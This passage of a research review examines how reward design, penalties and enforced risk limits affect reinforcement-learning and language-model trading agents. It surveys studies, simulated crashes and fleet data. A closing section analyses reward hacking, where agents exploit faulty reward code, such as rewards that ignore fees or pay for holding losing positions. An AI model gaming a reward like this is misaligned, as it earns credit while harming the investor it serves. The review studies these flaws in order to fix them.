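The penalty approaches 8 dollars and the position approaches 6 shares, without the designer having to guess the 8 dollars. This is an advantage over an ordinary penalty, because an investor can more easily name a maximum position than a penalty for exceeding it.

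The step size matters, though. With a step size of 5, the penalty jumps to 20, the agent sells everything, the penalty drops back to zero, the agent buys 10 shares again, and the cycle repeats forever. Methods of this kind can also be unstable in real training, and *SGPC* (2026) describes severe oscillations in reward and cost, especially near the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead restricts each policy update so that the expected cost should stay within the limit throughout training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method solves an approximate version of the problem and then checks each update before accepting it.

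Investment researchers have used learned multipliers for several purposes. In *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2019), the investor sets a target for average final wealth, and the agent tries to reach it with as little variance as possible. If the average ends up above the target, the multiplier changes so that the agent takes less risk. *Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) penalises an agent for quoting option prices that would give other traders a riskless profit. Part of the penalty weight is fixed, and the agent chooses the rest. Setting the chosen part to zero gives the highest immediate reward, but the paper argues that long-term rewards can favour a higher weight.

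### What a bound on the average allows

The standard constraint limits only the expected cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Suppose the investor wants an average maximum drawdown of no more than 5 per cent per episode. A policy with a drawdown of 2 per cent in 95 episodes out of 100 and 60 per cent in the other five satisfies this, because

$$0.95 \times 2 + 0.05 \times 60 = 4.9$$

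An investor who lost 60 per cent would not be comforted by the average.

Instead, the designer can limit CVaR, the average of the worst cases. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes this approach, and *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025) applies a CVaR constraint to stock trading. In the example, the average drawdown in the worst 5 per cent of episodes is 60 per cent, so a CVaR limit of 10 per cent would rule out the policy. But because CVaR is an average, a policy whose worst five episodes in 100 have drawdowns of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 30 per cent would meet the limit exactly.

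The designer could also set the cost to 1 whenever a breach occurs and limit the expected cost to zero. In theory this forbids every breach, but the program has to estimate the cost from a limited number of episodes. If a policy breaches the limit once in 1,000 episodes, there is a 67 per cent chance that 400 training episodes will contain no breach, in which case the multiplier will stay at zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that Lagrangian methods don't guarantee zero violations during training and that designers shouldn't confuse them with a hard safety filter.

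### Limits that the trading system enforces

A hard limit applies to each order. The simplest kind removes forbidden positions from the agent's choices. In *Continuous-time optimal investment with portfolio constraints* (2024), the agent experiments by drawing its position from a bell curve, and the constraint cuts the curve off at the smallest and largest positions allowed. If the smallest allowed position is zero, the agent can't sell short, even while experimenting.

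Another kind of risk limit corrects the agent's choice. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to limit drawdown. The program calculates a pessimistic return for each asset by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the asset's recent average return. If the agent's portfolio fails the safety condition, the program replaces it with the closest portfolio that passes.

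In a simplified version with one asset, an account has fallen from 10,000 dollars to 9,200, and the maximum drawdown is 10 per cent, so it can lose another 200 dollars. The asset's average daily return is 0.05 per cent and its standard deviation is 1 per cent. If the program subtracts three standard deviations from the average, the pessimistic return is −2.95 per cent, and the largest position it allows is 200 / 0.0295, or about 6,780 dollars. If the price then falls by 5 per cent, the account loses 339 dollars and the drawdown reaches 11.4 per cent, which breaks the limit even though the program followed its rule.

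A trading system controls its orders but not prices, so it can guarantee a maximum position but usually not a maximum loss. Stop orders don't guarantee one either. Suppose an agent with 10,000 dollars holds a position of 50,000 dollars and has a stop order 2 per cent below the current price. The planned loss is 1,000 dollars. If the price drops 15 per cent overnight, the order fills at the lower price and the agent loses 7,500 dollars. Limiting the loss from that drop to 1,000 dollars would require capping the position at about 6,670 dollars.

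Conventional trading firms already have to use hard limits. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires American brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. European rules require algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) illustrates the danger of unchecked algorithms with Knight Capital, where one lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) finds that papers on newer agents often mention position limits and emergency stops but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce.

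*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that bets on prediction markets, where contracts pay out if an event happens. A program outside the model caps the size of each trade, the total amount at risk and the amount at risk on any single event. It also closes positions that lose too much and stops new trades after a large drawdown. The researchers replayed old forecasts with different trading rules. Betting 10 dollars on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7 per cent of the money staked, while adding the outside checks reduced the loss to 4.7 per cent. Varying the stakes with a cautious version of Kelly's formula turned the loss into a gain of 15.9 per cent. The replay is weak evidence for the limits, because it included only 42 trades with the checks, and those checks also screened out low-confidence forecasts. It also held positions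 until the outcome was known where possible, so it didn't test the rule for closing losing positions.

Risk limits can't make a bad strategy profitable. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi. The system prevented borrowing and capped each position at 15 per cent of the account. All six models lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent over 57 days. A cap on each position also doesn't limit the number of bad trades. An agent that loses 15 per cent of its account ten times in a row has less than 20 per cent left.

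### Six months of trading by two fleets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides much larger-scale evidence about the systems around trading agents. It covers two fleets of language-model agents on platforms run by the researchers' own laboratory. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded speculative cryptocurrencies with real money for 21 days in early 2026. The second had between 500 and 599 agents over its history and traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date, from June to August. Most of its agents used simulated money at live prices.

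In that fleet, users set their agent's risk tolerance on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra level added 0.425 to leverage on average. Market conditions had almost no effect on leverage. When the researchers divided 6,400 closed positions into six groups by recent price volatility, median leverage was exactly 5 in every group, even though the most volatile group had 5.7 times the volatility of the least volatile.

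At a leverage of 5, a price fall of about 20 per cent would wipe out the trader's stake. If hourly price changes are independent, a fall of that size is about 13 daily standard deviations in the calmest group but only 2.3 in the wildest. The share of positions that were liquidated, or closed by the exchange because the margin had run out, was 0.7 per cent in the calmest group and 4.3 per cent in the wildest. A fixed leverage cap would also allow more risk when prices are more volatile, so Barton and colleagues recommend that the order system adjust leverage to volatility.

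Liquidations made up 3.2 per cent of positions but 74 per cent of gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from trend-following agents with the highest trading frequency setting, which held only about 11 per cent of positions. Trend-following agents with lower frequency settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose these settings, so the comparison doesn't prove that lowering the frequency would have prevented the losses, but it does show where a limit would matter most.

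Asking the model to be careful didn't help. Some agents calculated how far the price could move before liquidation and stated the figure before trading. Their positions were the same size as other agents', and their liquidation rate was higher, at 5.8 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents' own exits with a mechanical rule that closes a position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.57), and about 60 per cent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested made the fleet profitable.

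The agents couldn't predict whether prices would rise or fall well enough to profit. They won 41 per cent of their trades over four days in August, compared with 50 per cent for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Neither extra information nor a different prompt produced a reliable profit. The exit rule saved money by limiting losses on bad trades.

The simulation probably overstates how well the exit rule works, because every simulated order fills at the current price. The simulator also liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have. An enforced rule also depends on working software. In one 48-hour period, a technical fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

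### Limits in a simulated crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined 15 published designs for language-model trading agents. None of the papers describes a loss limit that the system enforces regardless of the model's output. Seven designs have released code, and none of it enforces a stop-loss, position cap or drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, a popular system, the stop-loss is a number that the model writes into its report. The QuantAgent paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the code contains neither. The releases are prototypes that cannot send orders to a broker, but anyone who connects one to a real account has to add the missing limits.

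To estimate the harm that missing risk limits could cause, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for a single stock worth 100 dollars a share. They prompted three language models for trading decisions in various market conditions, then created hundreds of simple agents that made those decisions with the same probabilities. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, because TradingAgents takes at least that long to make one.

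They tested two controls. A trading halt freezes all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Loss limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent, but don't sell its holdings. The table shows the average maximum fall in price with 400 agents that copy the model DeepSeek.

| Controls | Fake bad news | Moderate selling by others | Heavy selling by others |
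|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Trading halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Without controls, the agents nearly doubled the fall during heavy selling. Either control removed that effect. The loss limits worked less well after the fake news because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3 per cent.

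Critics of stop orders say that these orders force sales at the worst moment, and the simulation supports that criticism. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limits with stops that sold each agent's shares after a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger more stops, which triggered others. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend halting an agent that breaches a limit instead of selling its position.

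This doesn't contradict the result from Barton and colleagues. They assumed that an agent's sale doesn't affect the price, which is reasonable for one small account. That assumption fails when hundreds of agents have similar stops on the same share.

Halting also has drawbacks. In calm markets, the trading halt stopped the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour on average, and agents based on Gemini, another model, 2.4 times. The simulation also favours holding, because some of its traders always push the price back towards the share's true value. Wang and Saxena tested a lasting 8 per cent fall in that value, and investors whose agents had the controls still did better. But the simulation covers only an hour, and an agent that can't sell would lose much more if the price kept falling for weeks. If the agent has borrowed money, the broker may sell its position anyway, so halting is safest when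 combined with a low cap on leverage.

The exact numbers also depend on the timing of the agents' decisions. When each agent had its own decision interval, between 60 and 600 seconds, the fake news caused a crash of at least 5 per cent in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent of runs with 600 agents.

### Trading at the limit

Another objection is that a profit-seeking agent will routinely take as much risk as the limit allows. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Dynamic Financial Investment* (2020) makes this point about variance. In a standard portfolio problem, if the agent can reach the upper bound on variance, the best policy has exactly that variance. A limit on leverage has the same effect. In the earlier comparison of log and plain profit rewards, a leverage cap of 3 would lead both agents to choose 3 every day.

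One reply is that the designer should cap leverage at a level the investor would accept every day. Another is that the designer should combine the cap with a reward that accounts for risk, and set the cap above the leverage that this reward favours. The cap then matters only if the agent overestimates its returns.

Training behind a limit can also hide what the agent would do without it. If the system caps every order at a leverage of 3, asking for 30 earns the same reward as asking for 3, so the agent has no reason to learn to ask for less. If the limit later fails, as the protective orders did in the second fleet, the full order reaches the market. A small penalty for each order that exceeds the limit would teach the agent to stay within it. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines its hard drawdown rule with a softer term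 in training for a similar reason, and reports that this reduces the need for corrections.

### Risks that the limit does not measure

A limit on one kind of risk can push an agent towards another. Suppose the system forbids leverage and the agent can choose between two assets. The first has an average daily return of 0.05 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The second has an average daily return of 0.06 per cent and a standard deviation of 4 per cent. An agent with a profit-only reward puts its whole account in the second asset. It obeys the limit but accepts four times the standard deviation for an extra 0.01 percentage points of average daily return.

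Options make this problem much worse. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sells a put option with an agreed price of 100 dollars and buys one at 95 as protection. It receives 1 dollar per share overall, and each contract covers 100 shares, so it can lose at most (5 − 1) × 100 = 400 dollars. If it receives the same 1 dollar per share without buying the protective option, it can lose 9,900 dollars. A cap on the number of contracts sold would allow both trades.

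The same study looked at 26 systems that let language models trade options or advise on such trades. Of the 22 that can place orders, 10 enforce some limit outside the model before a trade, but only 4 calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it. In 13 of the 26, the agent can enter trades with no maximum loss.

The remedy is to limit the loss itself wherever the system can calculate it in advance. The calculation takes one line for the two put trades, and any limit below 9,900 dollars would block the second. A call option sold without protection has no maximum loss, like a short position, so the system would have to reject it unless the agent also held the shares or bought another call.

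## Does changing the reward change how much risk the agent takes?

All four views assume that a trained agent does what its reward encourages. If a designer adds a drawdown penalty and the next agent has smaller drawdowns, the penalty may not be the cause. The next agent may also have started from different random numbers, and its training may have gone better for unrelated reasons. A fair test keeps the agent and the data fixed, changes only the reward, repeats the training many times, and measures return and risk on prices not used in training. Bertašius (2025) notes in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading* that direct comparisons of different types of reward are scarce.

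### Returns and risk-adjusted rewards on American shares

John Moody and his colleagues began this line of work in 1997 and 1998 by proposing the differential Sharpe ratio as an alternative to profit. According to *Less is more* (Steinmeister, 2019), they later reported impressive results on artificial prices, currencies and the S&P 500, and their trader beat one that used Q-learning. That comparison is between learning methods, so it doesn't show which reward is better.

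Two decades later, Steinmeister compared three rewards: returns, the differential Sharpe ratio and the differential downside deviation ratio. He trained 30 traders with each. Every trader was a single artificial neuron with 86 inputs drawn from past share returns, bond yields and interest rates. Each month it took a position in the S&P 500, from fully short to fully long, and also invested in Treasury bills. Trading cost 0.5 per cent. Steinmeister used 240 months of data for training, the next 200 months to choose settings and the last 330 months for testing.

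Steinmeister expected the two risk-adjusted rewards to produce steadier, less risky traders. Instead, the return traders performed best on average in the test and had smaller maximum drawdowns, partly because they traded less. The downside traders split into two groups, one very successful and one poor. Their Sharpe ratio was below the market's, so their extra return came with a more than proportional rise in volatility. Steinmeister presents these results mostly as box plots, without exact returns, volatilities or drawdowns. He also describes the Sharpe traders inconsistently. In one chapter they beat the market during the 200 months before the test, and in another they did about as well as Treasury bills over the same months.

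One of his explanations is that the estimates of risk were too noisy and gave the traders confusing rewards. His settings make this plausible. The moving averages in his differential Sharpe ratio had an $\eta$ of 0.08, so they reflected roughly the last 12 months. If a strategy has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 and its monthly returns are independent and normally distributed, its moving average return will still be negative about 29 per cent of the time. The differential Sharpe ratio rewards risk whenever that average is negative, which would fit his description of the Sharpe traders' positions as noisy and indecisive.

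The comparison has two weaknesses. The Sharpe traders went through the training data 100 times and the others 500 times, with different settings to prevent overfitting, so the reward wasn't the only difference. Steinmeister also barred the traders from borrowing, which removed the main danger of the return reward, the one that won. He points out that this reward might otherwise teach a trader to hold the market with leverage, which would raise its return and its risk together.

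### Five kinds of reward on one exchange rate

Bertašius compared five kinds of reward on the euro-dollar exchange rate, using prices every 15 minutes from January 2022 to May 2025. The agent was a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the values in Q-learning, and it could not hold a position larger than its account. He trained it five times with each reward on the first 70 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, which covered about a year.

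The imitation reward is the agent's profit minus the profit of an oracle with perfect knowledge of the trend. The self-rewarding scheme trains a second network to predict an expert's score for each action, and the agent's reward is the higher of the prediction and the score. The table shows the average test results for the version of each reward that he chose to analyse in detail.

| Reward | Return | Implied volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Trades |
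|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 9.3% | 8.1% | 1.14 | 7.6% | 186 |
| Return adjusted for downside risk | 2.2% | 7.2% | 0.30 | 10.0% | 273 |
| Profit minus several penalties | 6.6% | 6.9% | 0.96 | 4.0% | 959 |
| Self-rewarding | 6.3% | 8.1% | 0.77 | 8.6% | 353 |
| Imitation | −3.1% | 9.0% | −0.34 | 11.5% | 53 |

The drawdowns are percentages of the starting account. The volatility column is the return divided by the Sharpe ratio, which is a fair estimate if the ratio is annualized and the test lasted a year.

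Compared with the plain profit reward, the reward that adjusts for downside risk cut the return by about three quarters, barely lowered volatility and increased the drawdown. The thesis's conclusion that risk-adjusted rewards lowered drawdowns contradicts its own tables. The agent whose reward subtracted penalties for risk, trading costs and drawdown had about half the drawdown of the profit agent.

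That agent also traded five times as often as the profit agent, although its reward penalised trading costs. The thesis describes a simulator with commissions and spreads, but lists the lack of transaction costs among its limitations. If trades were free, the cost penalty had no effect. The agent earned about 0.7 dollars per trade on an account of 10,000, so an extra cost of 0.007 per cent of the account per trade would have wiped out its profit, compared with seven times that for the profit agent.

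The imitation reward subtracts the oracle's profit, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. This should leave the best policy unchanged, as subtracting the result of not trading did for solar producers. Yet the agent trained on this reward lost money, while the agent rewarded for profit made 9.3 per cent. The self-rewarding scheme does change which actions the agent should prefer. If an action's true score is zero and the prediction is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the average reward is 0.5, because overestimates raise the reward and underestimates don't lower it.

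### An agent that stops after its first gain

Suri, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *TradeR*, compared three rewards that contain no explicit term for risk. They used one-minute prices for 35 American shares from April 2019 to March 2020, a period that includes the crash at the start of the pandemic. One part of the agent chose the size of each order and another decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They trained it five times, with a method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), on each of these rewards:

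- the agent's current balance;
- its profit since the start of the episode;
- its gain or loss in the latest step.

Using the balance as the reward worked best. The gain per step was so noisy that it hindered learning. When the reward was profit since the start, the agent often made an early gain and then did nothing. Suri and colleagues attribute this to holding, which leaves that reward unchanged.

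If the balance means the whole account, it equals the starting sum plus the profit so far. The two rewards then differ by a constant at every step and should favour the same policy in episodes of fixed length. They are no longer equivalent if bankruptcy ends the episode. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 dollars, gains 50, and then goes bankrupt with 1,000 steps left. For each of those steps, it loses a reward of about 10,050 under the balance reward, but only 50 under the profit reward. Suri and colleagues mention the threat of going bust as a reason why the balance encourages the agent to act.

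The comparison uses learning curves, which reflect how easily the agent learned from each reward more than they reflect the volatility or drawdown an investor would have faced. The shares tested were the year's 20 best and 15 worst performers, so shares with ordinary returns might give a different result.

### Penalties in a leveraged simulator

Saidd is the only one of these researchers to allow leverage, up to 30 times the account. His agent traded euros against dollars every hour and learned by Double DQN, a variant of Q-learning that uses separate networks to choose the next action and to estimate its value. He switched on the eleven parts of the reward in stages, from profit alone to the full set. In the last two rows of the table, he kept the full reward and changed something else.

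| Agent | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 27.8% | 0.41 | 10.5% |
| Stage 2 | 12.2% | 0.24 | 8.6% |
| Stage 3 | 41.2% | 0.64 | 5.4% |
| Stage 4 | 43.2% | 0.69 | 5.7% |
| Stage 5 | 41.7% | 0.59 | 4.1% |
| Stage 6 | 24.6% | 0.41 | 7.7% |
| Full reward | 57.1% | 0.77 | 2.3% |
| Full reward, ordinary DQN | 24.6% | 0.37 | 8.7% |
| Full reward, three actions instead of ten | 33.2% | 2.43 | 0.3% |

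All six agents with extra reward terms had smaller drawdowns than the profit-only agent. Their returns rose at some stages and fell at others, so adding terms didn't consistently raise or lower them.

But the other changes affected risk about as much as the reward did. With the full reward, replacing Double DQN with ordinary DQN raised the drawdown from 2.3 to 8.7 per cent, most of the way back to the profit-only figure. Removing seven of the agent's possible actions cut the drawdown to 0.3 per cent and tripled the Sharpe ratio, which would have helped an investor who wanted a cautious agent more than adjusting the reward.

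These figures all come from the training data and a single seed, and a separate experiment suggests they are unstable. In that experiment, which also allowed all ten actions, the agent returned 13.1 per cent with a drawdown of 6.8 per cent. The paper's description suggests that the reward and other settings were the same as for the full-reward agent above. If so, the two agents' returns differ by 44 percentage points under the same settings, almost as much as the widest gap between any two rewards in the table. The published Sharpe ratios are also hard to interpret. The paper gives annual volatility for only two agents in the table, both with the full reward and all ten actions: 4.1 per cent for Double DQN and 3.4 per cent for ordinary DQN. With annual returns of 14.8 and 6.4 per cent, their Sharpe ratios should be about 3.6 and 1.9, but the paper reports 0.77 and 0.37.

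### A correct reward that the agent failed to follow

Nobody knows the best policy in any of these experiments, so if an agent takes too much risk, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) separated these explanations by training agents on a game that mathematicians had already solved.

The game has a broker who takes orders from two kinds of client. One client has private information about where the price is going, and the others trade at random. The broker ends up with inventory and must decide how fast to trade in the public market to offset it. Fast trading is expensive, while slow trading leaves the broker exposed to price changes. The exact solution for the trading speed is a weighted sum:

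$$v^\star = P_1 Q^B + P_2 Q^I + P_3 Y + g_1\alpha + g_2\xi$$

Here $Q^B$ and $Q^I$ are the broker's and the informed client's inventories, and $Y$ is the effect of past trades on the price. The informed client's signal is $\alpha$, and the flow of random orders is $\xi$. The weights change over time in a known way.

The broker's payoff is its final cash and inventory value minus a penalty for the square of any leftover inventory. Wong and Campajola derived a reward for each step whose expected total equals this payoff, apart from a constant, and checked it numerically. They also showed that, without limits on trading speed, a policy's shortfall from the best payoff is

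$$J^\star - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k c_k\left(v_k - v_k^\star\right)^2\right]$$

where every $c_k$ is positive. Every departure from the solution therefore lowers the expected payoff, and a policy that earns the maximum reward must trade at exactly the right speed.

They trained the broker with PPO, the same method as in *TradeR*. PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected, but limits how much the policy can change in one update. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected result. They trained five agents of each type for four million steps each. The table shows the average payoff on 250 price paths not used in training.

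| Information | Reference strategy | Ordinary network | Network with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker sees everything | 0.13 | −7.06 | −39.19 |
| Client's inventory and signal hidden | 0.13 | −21.68 | −24.11 |

The reference is the exact solution when the broker sees everything. When some information is hidden, the reference is a rule that estimates the missing values from past orders and then applies the same formula. The reward was correct in every case, but the trained agents still did much worse than the reference. The ordinary network came close to the solution only when Wong and Campajola removed the random orders.

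The network could represent a good policy. In the version without random orders, the researchers trained it directly on the correct actions, and it reproduced them with a typical error of about 2 on a scale from −100 to 100. The critic seems more likely to be the problem. Its estimates distinguished situations that led to higher payoffs, but they were bad for comparing actions. The researchers picked 120 situations and compared two nearby trading speeds in each. The critic's ranking matched simulated results 51.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. One action lasts only 1/5,000 of an episode, so its effect is tiny compared with everything else that determines the payoff.

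Potential-based shaping should help with this problem, but Wong and Campajola's test of it was inconclusive. They used the exact value of each state as the potential, which is about the best choice a designer could make. The expected reward at each step then equals minus the value lost through that step's mistake, so the agent can learn whether it chose well without waiting for later rewards. The average payoff rose by 1.57 (95 per cent confidence interval −5.00 to 8.14), and it rose in only three of five pairs of runs. The original shortfall was about 7, so the interval includes both a full recovery and a serious deterioration. Shaping also increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75 per cent, which may have cancelled some of its benefit.

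Multiplying every reward by 100 had a much clearer effect. It lowered the payoff in all five runs, by 29 on average (interval 25 to 34), even though it cannot change which policy is best. Reward size can therefore distort any comparison of reward formulas. A differential Sharpe ratio and a change in account value can differ by orders of magnitude, so an agent may do better with one only because its size suits the learning settings.

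The game is only one test, with one algorithm and a few settings, so the results don't prove that PPO can't solve it. More exploration early in training helped when there were no random orders, and other adjustments might help when there are. But the results show that a designer can't judge a reward by the trained agent alone. Someone who didn't know the solution might see the broker losing money and raise the inventory penalty, even though the penalty was already right.

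Starting from a good policy helped a little. The researchers halved the trading cost, kept the old solution as a base and let PPO learn a correction to it. All five agents improved, but the correction closed only 2.2 per cent of the gap to the new solution.

### Why many reported gains are unreliable

A year of returns says little about a strategy's Sharpe ratio, however often the agent trades. If returns are independent and the ratio isn't extreme, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio measured over $T$ years is roughly

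$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

The standard error is about 1 for the one-year test by Bertašius, so the profit agent's ratio of 1.14 and the downside agent's ratio of 0.30 could easily come from two strategies of equal quality. In *Towards Smarter Trading*, Li (2026) tested a language model trained to trade five shares. The test lasted about five months, which gives a standard error of 1.6. To distinguish two unrelated strategies whose true ratios differ by 0.5, a researcher would need about 31 years of data. Comparing strategies that hold similar positions takes less data, because market movements affect both.

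More training runs don't show how the agents would do in another period. Bertašius reports a standard deviation of only 0.17 for the profit agent's Sharpe ratio, but that measures how much five agents differed in the same year. Steinmeister had 30 traders for each reward, but also only one history of the S&P 500.

Using too few runs is a separate problem, because training results depend partly on chance. With five runs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average, and with one run no interval can be calculated. In the shaping experiment, the five pairs of runs varied so much that Wong and Campajola would have needed about 45 pairs to distinguish an improvement of 1.57 from zero. Saidd acknowledges that currency-trading studies rarely report how results vary between seeds, and that results from one seed, including his own, are only descriptive.

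Researchers can also bias a test by using it to choose the agent. Bertašius saved the agent after each of 50 training episodes, scored every version on the test period, and appears to have reported the best. As with Lo's 30 funds without skill, the best of many measured ratios is high by luck alone. The best of 50 independent agents without skill would average about 2.25. Versions from one training run resemble one another, so the bias is smaller, but it could still account for much of a ratio of 1.14. Choosing the best version also favours rewards whose results vary more from episode to episode, because they are more likely to produce one lucky version.

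The remedy is to choose the agent using one set of data and report its results on another. Wong and Campajola used 50 price paths for selection and 250 for the final test. They can generate as many paths as they like in a simulated game, but real markets have only one price history, and researchers who repeatedly test on the same years will gradually fit their methods to those years.

### Effects that recur across studies

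Penalizing a particular risk directly usually reduces it. In Bertašius's test, the agent with several penalties had the smallest drawdown, and in Saidd's simulator, every stage beyond profit alone reduced drawdown. The market-making experiments, where asymmetric dampening reduced the standard deviation of profit for all ten shares, fit this pattern, as does Hanetho's variance penalty for gas traders. There are exceptions, such as the stock-trading agent whose drawdown grew when Xia and colleagues counted losses slightly more than gains. But the pattern appears across different markets and learning methods, which makes it more credible than any single result.

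Rewards based on a ratio reduce risk less dependably than inventory or drawdown penalties. Saffell's downside reward halved drawdowns on artificial prices, but Steinmeister and Bertašius found that similar rewards did not reduce risk on real prices. A likely reason is that the penalties use quantities the simulator records exactly, while a ratio depends on an average return that the program has to estimate from noisy data.

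Penalties had no consistent effect on returns or on how often the agents traded. Each increased in some of these experiments and decreased in others. A designer therefore can't assume that a safer reward will reduce profit, or that it will increase profit by making training easier.

None of these comparisons tests profit-only rewards with an agent that can both borrow and choose its own stake, which is where they should be most dangerous. Steinmeister and Bertašius capped positions at the value of the account. Saidd allowed leverage of 30, but his agent traded in fixed lots and could add to a position only a limited number of times. Its profit-only version had a maximum drawdown of 10.5 per cent. At full leverage, a price move of about 0.35 per cent against the agent would have caused the same loss.

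## How agents have raised the reward without serving the investor

An agent can earn a high reward because its program adds up profit wrongly, because the simulator allows trades that no real market would, or because the agent has learned which shares happened to do well in the training data. Dharna and colleagues note that researchers seldom document such surprises formally and mostly pass them on as anecdotes. For trading agents, some of the most detailed records are bug reports about free software. A few of these reports describe what a trained agent did, while others only point out a flaw that an agent could exploit, which is weaker evidence.

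### A positive reward on a losing account

In 2021, a user trained an agent with PPO in a customised version of gym-anytrading, a library that provides simulated markets for trading agents, then ran the agent ten times. Lightrun's *Regarding Reward and Profit* reproduces the user's report. The table lists the runs in order of reward. A final account below 1 means a loss.

| Total reward (millions) | Final account, starting from 1 |
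|---|---|
| 53.9 | 1.018 |
| 51.1 | 1.013 |
| 48.9 | 1.012 |
| 24.4 | 0.984 |
| 20.1 | 0.984 |
| 19.2 | 0.983 |
| 18.0 | 0.982 |
| 14.8 | 0.977 |
| 14.6 | 0.977 |
| −2.4 | 0.961 |

In six of the ten runs, the reward was positive even though the account lost money. The user asked how this could happen and added that the agent seemed to trade too often.

After reading the library's code, another user described the likely cause in *Do the trading environments only allow for 1 share to be held* (ShinyOrbThing, 2024). The reward adds up price differences for a single share, whereas the profit figure is calculated after fees and as if the agent invested its whole account in every purchase.

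Suppose fees are 0.5 per cent each way, and the agent buys at 100 and sells at 100.50. The reward is +0.50, but the account is down by about 0.5 per cent. Even without fees, an agent can earn a positive reward while losing money. If it buys at 10 and sells at 5, then buys at 100 and sells at 110, the price differences add up to +5. The account halves and then grows by 10 per cent, so it ends 45 per cent down. An agent that made neither trade would keep all its money but earn a lower reward of zero.

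This reward is therefore hackable, but the ten runs don't show that the agent hacked it. Runs with higher rewards almost always ended with more money (only the runs with rewards of 14.6 and 14.8 million were out of order), and the correlation between reward and final account was above 0.99. However, zero reward didn't correspond to breaking even. A straight line through the results puts a run with zero reward at a loss of nearly 4 per cent, as one would expect if the reward ignored fees. Ignored fees would also explain the frequent trading, but the user didn't show the customised environment, so only the mismatch was observed, not its cause. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measure of success separately from the training reward, which is how this user noticed the problem.

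### Losing reward while holding cash

TensorTrade is another free library for training trading agents. In *Fix BSH action scheme and PBR reward for correct trading behavior*, the contributor rhamnett (2026) reported several faults in its default reward, which multiplied the agent's position by the change in price. The position was 1 while the agent held the asset and −1 after it sold. But the agent couldn't go short, so after a sale it held cash. If it sold at 110 and the price rose to 115, it received a reward of −5 for a short position it didn't have.

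The contributor called this the critical bug, argued that it taught agents never to sell, and reported that a strategy with a 13 per cent profit had a negative total reward. The algebra suggests a milder fault. Let $h_t$ be 1 when the agent holds the asset and 0 when it holds cash, and let $\Delta p_t$ be the change in price. The faulty rewards add up to

$$\sum_t (2h_t - 1)\,\Delta p_t = 2\sum_t h_t\,\Delta p_t - \sum_t \Delta p_t$$

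The first sum on the right is the correct reward. The second is the price change over the whole episode, which the agent can't influence when the simulator replays old prices. Suppose the price rises from 100 to 130, and the agent buys at the start and sells at 113.

| Policy | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | 30 | 30 |
| Sell at 113 | 13 | −4 |
| Stay in cash | 0 | −30 |

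Both columns rank the policies in the same order, so this bug doesn't change which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. Doubling the reward could still affect training, because Wong and Campajola found that multiplying a reward by a much larger number changed what an agent learned.

Another fault, leaving commissions out of the reward, does change the best policy. It gave the agent a reason to make any trade with an expected gain, however small. The proposed fix subtracts the price times the commission rate from the reward whenever the agent trades. At a price of 100 dollars and a rate of 0.3 per cent, a purchase is then worthwhile only if the price rises by more than 30 cents. The report shows these faults in the code but does not show a trained agent exploiting them.

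*Reward Scheme*, part of the TensorTrade library's documentation, describes a "simple profit" option that gives the agent 2 for buying, 1 for each step of holding and −1 for each step without a position, and counts the profit or loss only when the agent sells. An agent that buys once and holds for the next 99 steps would collect 101, even if the price fell almost to zero. The documentation doesn't mention any agent that learned this, but any agent that maximised the reward over many steps would have a strong reason to keep losing positions.

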